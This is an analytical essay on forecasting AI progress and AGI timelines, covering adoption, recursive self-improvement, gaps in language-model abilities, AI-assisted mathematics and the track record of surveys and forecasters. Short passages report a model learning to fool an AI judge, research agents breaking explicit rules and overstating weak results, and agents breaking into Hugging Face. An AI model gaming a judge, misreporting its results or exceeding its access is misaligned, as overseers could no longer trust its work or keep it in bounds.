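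They summarise their reply as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, even though most used AI for something.

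Thinking models also show how quickly some barriers to adoption can fall. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began deciding automatically when to think. Having to choose a model from a menu had apparently held people back, and OpenAI removed that step with one product release. Barriers like professional liability will last much longer, but forecasters shouldn't assume that slow adoption always has deep causes.

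Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has removed one source of delay. People adopted the internet gradually as computers got cheaper and connections improved, which gave them years to learn. With AI, everybody gets access at once and has to decide almost immediately whether to use it. They think this speeds up diffusion slightly but makes it feel dramatically faster.

Revenue is better evidence of fast diffusion than user numbers, because customers who only try a product out of curiosity don't keep paying for it. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is only about 0.1% of world output, which is compatible with decades of gradual change. But if it tripled every year for three years, it would reach between 2% and 3%, which would be hard to call gradual even if much of the money came from a few industries.

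### AI research that needs few customers

Diffusion matters much less if the most important use of AI is inside the companies that build it. Anthropic's researchers can use Claude to design the next model without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it, and they are unusually keen and skilled users. Mowshowitz thinks a loop in which AI helps build better AI is already running there. If that loop produced AI far better than people at nearly everything, slow adoption of the 2026 models would be little help in predicting what happened next.

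Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI can't overcome external bottlenecks by improving its own technical design. A better model still has to learn from patients, customers and courts, and needs their permission to act. They wrote in the guide that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They also wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

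*Lab vs. Life* mentions a possible answer to the argument about external bottlenecks. An AI that became superhuman at coding might pick up general skills along the way, such as planning and noticing its own mistakes. It would then need much less experience to learn another job, just as a person who changes careers doesn't need a million examples. Models would have to demonstrate this, for example by learning an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of ordinary instruction, because better coding scores wouldn't be enough evidence.

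The 2026 essays listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* include *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June) and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August). The August essay relies on two case studies from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, though METR's finding that models couldn't design useful evaluations suggests the same weakness. Neither finding rules out a faster research loop in which people choose the questions and AI does most of the work, which is largely what METR described at Anthropic.

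On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit to study what limits AI's effects on society, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. But they list the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects that need evidence, a more open position than "nowhere close". They also want institutions to reform and become more resilient, which would be sensible even if METR's estimate of the acceleration were too high.

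### What both sides agreed in November 2025

The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants tried and failed to find disagreements about the near future that both sides felt strongly about. Computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the authors together and wrote the first draft. They agreed on eleven points.

Most importantly, both sides expect AI to be a normal technology before strong AGI, with people moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs and industries handing over work slowly. They also agree that the result would not be normal if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They therefore disagree mainly about whether and how strong AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require long experience in the real world, while *AI 2027* expects automated AI research to produce it.

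Some of the shared predictions have held up poorly. One was that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress overall, "but not dramatically so". A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Another was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. This already looks wrong for mathematics, where models had solved hundreds of open problems by late 2026, unless "independently" means that the model also has to choose the problem.

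All five signatories thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but those from *AI 2027* agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Lifland's 2035 and their colleague Thomas Larsen's 2033. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of a TED-AI, roughly equivalent to strong AGI, arriving before 2028 at 35–65%, so at least some of them could probably no longer sign that part of the statement.

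The agreement on policy has lasted better because it depends less on dates. Both sides consider alignment (getting AI to act on the values and goals people intend) unsolved, and want other safeguards that would work even if it stays unsolved. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They also think AI's spread through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its weaknesses by using it. Both agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that companies should tell the public quickly about trends in capability. Anthropic fell partly short of that in 2026 by redacting parts of METR's report.

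## The argument that language models lack necessary abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will need long experience in the real world before it can match people at everything. Other critics doubt that language models could make much use of such experience, because of how companies build and train them. If these critics are right, progress could stop until somebody invents a different kind of system, as in the OECD's stall scenario. But some people who see the same weaknesses expect researchers to fix them within a few years.

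| | Date | Abilities considered missing or unproven | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI | October 2025 | Continual learning, reliable computer use | AGI is about a decade away |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Continual learning, memory, consistent reasoning | AGI in 2028 or 2029 (his October forecast) |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | September and November 2026 | Physical skills, learning from little practice | Language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence |
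| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist | October and November 2026 | Generality outside checkable fields, working without expert guidance | AGI has not arrived |

Karpathy gave his estimate in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Hassabis listed his gaps in an interview that Tom's Guide summarises, and LeCun's phrase comes from Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Karpathy and Hassabis both name continual learning as a gap, but their dates are six or seven years apart, so forecasters can agree that a gap exists without agreeing on how long it will take to close.

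### Continual learning

When a company finishes training a model, it stops changing the numbers in the network. A conversation changes only the text the model reads. If a manager corrects an AI agent's mistake on Monday, the agent will probably repeat it on Tuesday unless somebody has added the correction to its notes.

Companies could keep training the model on each day's work, but its skills share the same numbers, so adjusting them to teach a new skill can damage old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A company would also have to keep a separate version for each customer and test each one again for safety.

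Frequent releases partly make up for this. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under eleven weeks. Each new model can include lessons that are useful to everyone, but that doesn't help much with details specific to one firm, such as its filing system.

### Memory

Within a task, a model works from its context window, the text it can take in at once. Larger windows let it read more, but it still has to pick out the relevant part. Hassabis notes that assistants lose track of important details in long conversations.

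In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the blogger Lunt (2025) argues that a language model loses its working memory after every word, and that a network with 96 layers, like GPT-3, can't solve a problem that needs more than 96 steps in a row. His example is the Collatz problem, in which one repeatedly halves a number n if it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1.

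The claim about memory is wrong as stated. Each layer can use what the same layer computed for earlier words. But a conclusion from the last layer can reach the first layer only as written text, so some information is lost. The limit of 96 steps applies to a single word of output, and a model that writes out its reasoning can do the Collatz steps one line at a time. Lunt considers this a hack, and it may work badly for ideas that are hard to put into words.

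### Learning from few examples

Each training step changes a network only slightly, because a big change to fit one example would worsen its performance on others. Models therefore need a great many examples. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun writes that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while car companies have billions of hours of data and still no car that can drive itself everywhere.

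One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That is a reasonable objection, but 17 years contain about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion hours is still ten thousand times as many.

Models can also learn from a few examples in their context window without any change to the network. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models had become much better at this by September. So the gap is now largely in retaining what they learn, at least for tasks on a screen.

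### A model of the physical world

LeCun's main objection is that text describes the world only partly, so a system that learns to predict text won't learn enough about how objects behave. Predicting video in full detail would not easily solve this, because most of the detail is unpredictable and unimportant. A driver needs to know that a lorry is about to pull out, not how each leaf on a tree will move. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed training systems to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next and to plan with those predictions.

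His evidence about robots is strong. He points out that they can't come close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. His evidence about cars depends on a demanding standard, "level 5", which means driving anywhere a person could. Robotaxis already carry passengers, but only in chosen areas.

One of LeCun's earlier predictions failed. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object. Answering in words is much easier than carrying a full tray across a room, but LeCun had underestimated how much physical knowledge text contains.

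Weak physical skills would not prevent an AI from reaching most of the milestones that forecasters care about, such as taking over AI research from human researchers.

### Judgement without an answer key

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and no program can tell whether a research question is worth asking.

Even with a perfect checker, a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. A model that succeeds 1% of the time gets an average of about 0.08 bits per attempt. Karpathy objects that training reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes. The effect of reinforcing mistakes should mostly average out over many attempts, but long projects allow few attempts.

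When no program can check a model's answers, developers can have a second model judge them. Suppose 10% of a model's research reports are good, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It will approve 27% of all reports, and two-thirds of those will be bad. Training on these approvals would still help at first, because the judge is 4.5 times as likely to approve a good report as a bad one. But the model can also raise its score by learning what fools the judge. Karpathy described a judge that gave perfect marks to answers that trailed off into nonsense.

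*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement in two case studies. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for computing and access to the web. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected the results. These researchers graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission and gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

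The agents proposed ideas close to those of the real authors, but rejected them after testing them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated. They presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, or 7% of the time available, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also broke explicit rules about the paper's length and how often to get it reviewed, perhaps partly because of a failure of memory.

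The agents had to send drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, whereas a good researcher would have got better data or started again. The reviewers' ability to find flaws is somewhat encouraging for developers, because a model that can recognise much of what is wrong with a piece of research could help train another to do better research.

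Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own methods. Conference reviewing is also very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But scores of 1 and 2 aren't borderline, and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness reproduced nearly every failure. The larger uncertainty is whether models of late 2026 would do better. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

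### Mathematics and physics in late 2026

While agents were failing at open-ended research, AI produced mathematical results that few people had expected so soon. The table shows how far others had checked the main results by the end of November. It draws on Anthropic, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) and Inc. Russia.

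| Result | Produced by | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Improved result related to the Riemann hypothesis, August | Claude | Two Anthropic mathematicians examined it; a Lean version passed a standard checking tool |
| Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids, September | OpenAI's agents | Mathematicians thought it appeared correct but had not fully vetted it |
| Hundreds of results released together, October | An unreleased OpenAI model | McBurnett found the supplied Lean proofs internally consistent; OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors |
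| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Levent Alpöge with Claude | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and proof; the Clay Institute had not recognised it |
| A new approach to quantising gravity, 25 November | Venkatesa Chandrasekaran with GPT-6 Astra | Physicists were still debating the 83-page paper |
| The Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice, November | Nathaniel Craig with GPT-6 Astra | Craig said practical use would need more research |

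The Riemann proof has passed the most thorough checks. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in a file, but not that the statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore describes separate checks of the statement and the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the version in Mathlib, a shared library that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland at MIT found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an assumption.

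According to the same article, the checked proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broadest versions. The Clay Institute awards its $1 million prize only after a proof has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. The lack of a prize in 2026 is therefore no reason to doubt the proof.

It is harder to establish how much of the work Claude did. In August, somebody asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and it produced only a smaller result as a by-product. In November, Alpöge chose the starting point, a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced the technique with a series of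 linked transformations, and Claude determined the length of the series. He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end, and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but thinks current AI could not have found it without a brilliant mathematician directing it for months. Alpöge's account of the beginning of the work fits this claim better than his account of the end. The proof is strong evidence that models can find important new ideas but much weaker evidence that they can choose a promising direction on their own.

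Nobody yet understands the proof as a whole. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to have it written out in ordinary mathematics, and the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, and that this one doesn't. Their objection matters more for mathematics than for forecasts of capability, since finding a correct proof is a remarkable ability whether or not anyone can follow it. Still, the case fits the critics' argument well, because Lean could check each step of the proof, which was superb, but not the clarity of the explanation, which was terrible.

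### Whether training on checkable tasks carries over

Within two days of Alpöge's announcement, people were arguing about what it implied for other work. In Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including parts of building better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields, and that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

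These views are compatible, because Yudkowsky's claim is about other tasks that have a test, and weddings have none. It is harder to say whether practice on testable tasks improves work that nobody can test. It might, if models learn general habits such as planning, noticing mistakes and abandoning an approach that isn't working. Those habits help in mathematics and programming, but the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues didn't reliably use them in a six-day research project.

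Models also improved quickly in 2026 on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work. That could reflect transfer, but companies may have trained their models directly on similar office tasks. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complains that OpenAI disclosed neither its training methods nor how often its model had failed. He concludes that the October results could be either a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean "with no generality whatsoever".

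A company could settle much of this with an experiment. It would give one of two copies of a model extra training only on mathematics and code, then have experts compare the copies' open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it. If the extra training made no difference, forecasters should stop treating gains in mathematics as evidence about management or research judgement.

Limited transfer would be a much bigger obstacle to developing a Superhuman AI Researcher than to speeding up progress under human direction, because a training program's speed and a model's error rate are both easy to measure.

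### Sceptical predictions for 2027

Lunt made an unusually checkable list in 2025 of what he expected by the end of 2027.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI makes no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Wrong for mathematics, unless human guidance disqualifies the result |
| People broadly accept that language models are reaching a plateau | Little sign of it |
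| AI is not meaningfully improving itself | Doubtful since METR's study of Anthropic |
| Nothing particularly scary happens | Hard to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| AI doesn't outperform most AI researchers or coders | Open |
| No team uses AI to make a game of 2025 quality in one month by July 2027 | Open |
| Humanoid robots remain demonstrations rather than useful products | Open |
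| A person who buys a car still has to drive it | Open |

Lunt was right that models would work for much longer without supervision, especially on well-specified tasks. His main error was expecting the design of language models to prevent original ideas. His predictions about robots and cars seem more likely to be correct.

Mathematicians and forecasters were too cautious as well. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. One such miss is hard to reconcile with a plateau in AI capabilities, though it doesn't show that the 10% estimate was unreasonable.

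At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They listed ten tasks, and Marcus bet that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. One is converting written proofs into a form that a computer can check, which seems within reach given Anthropic's claim about Fermat's Last Theorem. Three others are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, each with little or no human involvement. Brundage needs eight to win, so AI would have to manage at least one of those three even if it did the other seven.

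## Surveys, forecasting panels and the record of past forecasts

Any one forecaster may be unusually bold or cautious, so it can help to look at the combined opinion of a large group. Three such groups regularly forecast when AGI, or something like it, will arrive. In 2026, the middle date was 2050 for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2042 for AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers and 2032 for the volunteers on Metaculus. The groups answered different questions, and the 2050 date comes with a condition that people often leave out.

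### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The institute's panel has over 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

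Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The question used the institute's demanding definition, which requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 80%. When asked to assume that this would happen, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

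So 2050 is a conditional median, which ignores the 20% chance that the panel never agrees before 2100. To get the overall chance of AGI by 2050, one multiplies the two probabilities:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

| AGI by | If it comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

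The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions, and the panelist who gave the median answer to one may not have given the median answer to the other.

On average, the same experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would at least equal that of electricity, although the table implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. Evidently they think AI can transform society even if it fails to beat good professionals in some occupations. They had raised their estimates of its impact slightly since the previous summer, and superforecasters had raised theirs by about twice as much.

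One of the panel's short-term forecasts was nearly met before the survey closed. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos.

Experts also gave a median of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. They imply that the horizon doubles about every seven months as it grows from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December, then only about every two and a half to three years until it reaches eight hours in 2030. Few panelists can have had a reason to expect such a sudden slowdown. Starting from the Mythos estimate, the horizon would reach eight hours in about September 2026 if it doubled every four months, and around the turn of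 the year even if it doubled every seven.

### AI Impacts and Metaculus

AI Impacts asks researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that for the latest survey the group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

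| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

This definition is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's in that it includes physical work, yet the forecast date is earlier. The definitions alone therefore can't explain why the two groups differ.

Metaculus's dates moved less in the year to July 2026. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the harder of its two questions, and its criteria include assembling a model car. In late October 2025 the median was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. A copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki on 15 March 2026 shows September 2032. On 26 July 2026 Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032 for this question and August 2028 for the easier, "weakly general" one.

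The forecast date for the harder question thus moved only eight months earlier during nine months of rapid progress in software and mathematics. That may be sensible, since such progress is weak evidence of when a robot will assemble a model car. All of these readings predate METR's November report, so they can't show whether Metaculus forecasters found it as persuasive as the AI Futures Project did.

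### Why the answers differ so much

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. The gap makes little sense, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do the tasks that make up every job. Portfolio adds that the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large. Respondents may picture a radiologist being replaced when they read "occupation" and a computer passing a test when they read "task". The change of wording moved the date by more than the difference between Dario Amodei's forecast and that of the median expert on the institute's panel.

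Questions about what other people will think are also easy to misread. In one early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of its panel would later choose each of three descriptions of AI progress. An answer of 20% for "rapid" doesn't necessarily mean a 20% chance of rapid progress, because a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid should give the same answer. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Its AGI question is clearer because a majority either agrees that AGI has arrived or doesn't, but the date includes any time the panel takes to recognise it.

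Survey results also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent to AI Impacts gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three respondents give a 50% chance of success by 2035, 2045 and 2150 respectively. The median date is 2045. But if they put the chance of success by 2045 at 70%, 50% and 5%, the average is 42%, so a group curve based on average probabilities reaches 50% later than 2045. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the harder Metaculus question, has shown an average date of 2036. A few very late possibilities can make an average later than a median, so Manifold's traders needn't disagree with Metaculus's forecasters.

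The choice of respondents could bias the results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts finds respondents through published papers, and the leading AI companies now publish less, so its surveys probably underrepresent people who work with the newest models.

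Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and got very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The poll was small, and its definition of AGI required AI only to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

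More than half of those 103 researchers thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. About two-thirds expected AGI within five years or thought it had already arrived, so at least 18% must have held both views.

Finally, AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026. Its *FAQ* still listed the results as coming "soon" in October 2025. Respondents answered just after o1 was released, so their forecasts don't take later language models into account. The 2042 forecast was already 21 months old when it was published, and it doesn't measure researchers' opinion in 2026.

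### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

In October, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were the main group to overestimate it.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
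|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
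| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI Impacts' respondents: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Todd expected faster progress on the two benchmarks than most of the panel did, but still greatly underestimated it. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon was more accurate. His worst forecast was a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. His forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

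He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of test scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a model go from 2% to 4% and predicts 6% next is expecting a sharp slowdown without realising it.

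These results provide less evidence than the number of rows suggests. Scores on the mathematics and programming tests probably rose for the same reason, the success of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so a forecaster who missed that would get them all wrong. The FrontierMath comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI corrected the test after Todd made his forecast. Nearly all the forecasts about the economy were close or correct.

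Like the panel, earlier forecasters underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI, though, both groups' forecasts were too low, superforecasters' more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Models scored well above expectations on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* again concluded that recent results showed the median expert substantially underestimating progress.

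Superforecasters often start from how often something has happened before and adjust cautiously. This works well for elections and wars but badly for a quantity that doubles every few months, at least while the doubling continues.

### Grading one's own predictions

The AI Futures Project found in February 2026 that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in August Lifland and colleagues put the pace at about 75%. In the scenario, a superhuman AI researcher arrives 29 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would arrive in January 2029, and at 75% in July 2028.

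A single percentage doesn't show that some measures ran ahead of the scenario and others fell behind it. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's figure for 2025, while its valuation lagged behind. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives two figures for progress on METR's time horizon. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the authors originally published, which contained an error, and 1.04 times as fast as on the curve their model should have produced. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, when the scenario had its largest company earning $38 billion. In November the authors estimated that the speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

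The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, has a longer record. By its own count in State of AI Report (2026), 33 of its 69 one-year predictions since 2018 came true (48%), 13 were partly right and 23 failed. Giving half credit for the partly right ones raises the score to 57%. It did best on what AI companies and their products would do, and worst on investment and geopolitics. Many of its failed predictions came true later, such as its 2018 prediction that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US–China trade war within a year.

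Readers can check the published verdicts, and some are generous. One prediction was that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy with a tenth of the parameters. The report counts this as a success because a Google model scored 89.53%, against 90.88% for the best model, but the Google model had about a fifth of the parameters, so it met neither condition. The latest verdicts look stricter, with two successes, five partial successes and three failures for 2025.

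Eight of the nine new predictions in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) describe events, such as a US state requiring businesses to accept cancellations from customers' AI agents. The ninth is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, argues that nobody will be able to grade it. He allows that it may be more of a declaration for the report's tenth year than a measurement, but thinks a date for AGI without a definition is uninformative whether or not people later call it right. His point is a good one, since AGI arrived years ago by Google DeepMind's lowest standard.

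A much more useful prediction on the list is that an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led research on models, given equal time and computing power. That is close to a Superhuman AI Researcher. An experiment could test this prediction, although people could still disagree about what counts as beating the humans.

Success rates like these can't be used to rank forecasters, because each chose different questions. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, twice the *State of AI Report*'s rate. But it is much easier to correctly predict that agents will remain unreliable for another year than that a particular company deal will collapse. A fair comparison requires forecasters to put probabilities on the same questions. Each forecast can then be given a Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated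 probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happened, someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81 and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.16. Averaging scores over many questions shows who forecasts well and limits the effect of any one surprise.

### What company leaders got wrong

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that the 90% forecast had not come true by September 2025. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, so the forecast was at least eight months late even at a company of enthusiastic users. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the head of Claude Code had claimed "pretty much 100%" in January, which is hard to reconcile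 with the later figure.

Observer also reports a newer forecast by Amodei, who said in January 2026 that AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. That period is nearly over, and the forecast looks likely to be wrong. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.

Other forecasts have missed by more. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades two predictions about 2025 as wrong. Sam Altman predicted that agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of it. Musk made his prediction in April 2024, according to Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*. The Ledger counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the International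 Mathematical Olympiad. But five is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are probably worse than average.

Todd thinks a good rule would have been to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. This rule fits Amodei's forecast about code reasonably well, at least inside Anthropic, but it is much less useful over longer periods. In October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. If the wait can be up to three times as long, AGI could come at any time from late 2028 to late 2035, a range that includes both his own forecast and Metaculus's.

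### Whether short-term accuracy says anything about AGI

Todd predicted in August 2025 that models would reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years away. They reached 94% in thirteen months, between four and five times as fast. If the panel's experts were wrong about AGI by the same factor, it would arrive in about five years, around 2031, rather than in 24. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and adjusting for that record instead would leave the experts' date of 2050 unchanged. The institute's definition of AGI lies somewhere between benchmark scores and economic effects, because it requires high performance in every desk job at a reasonable price.

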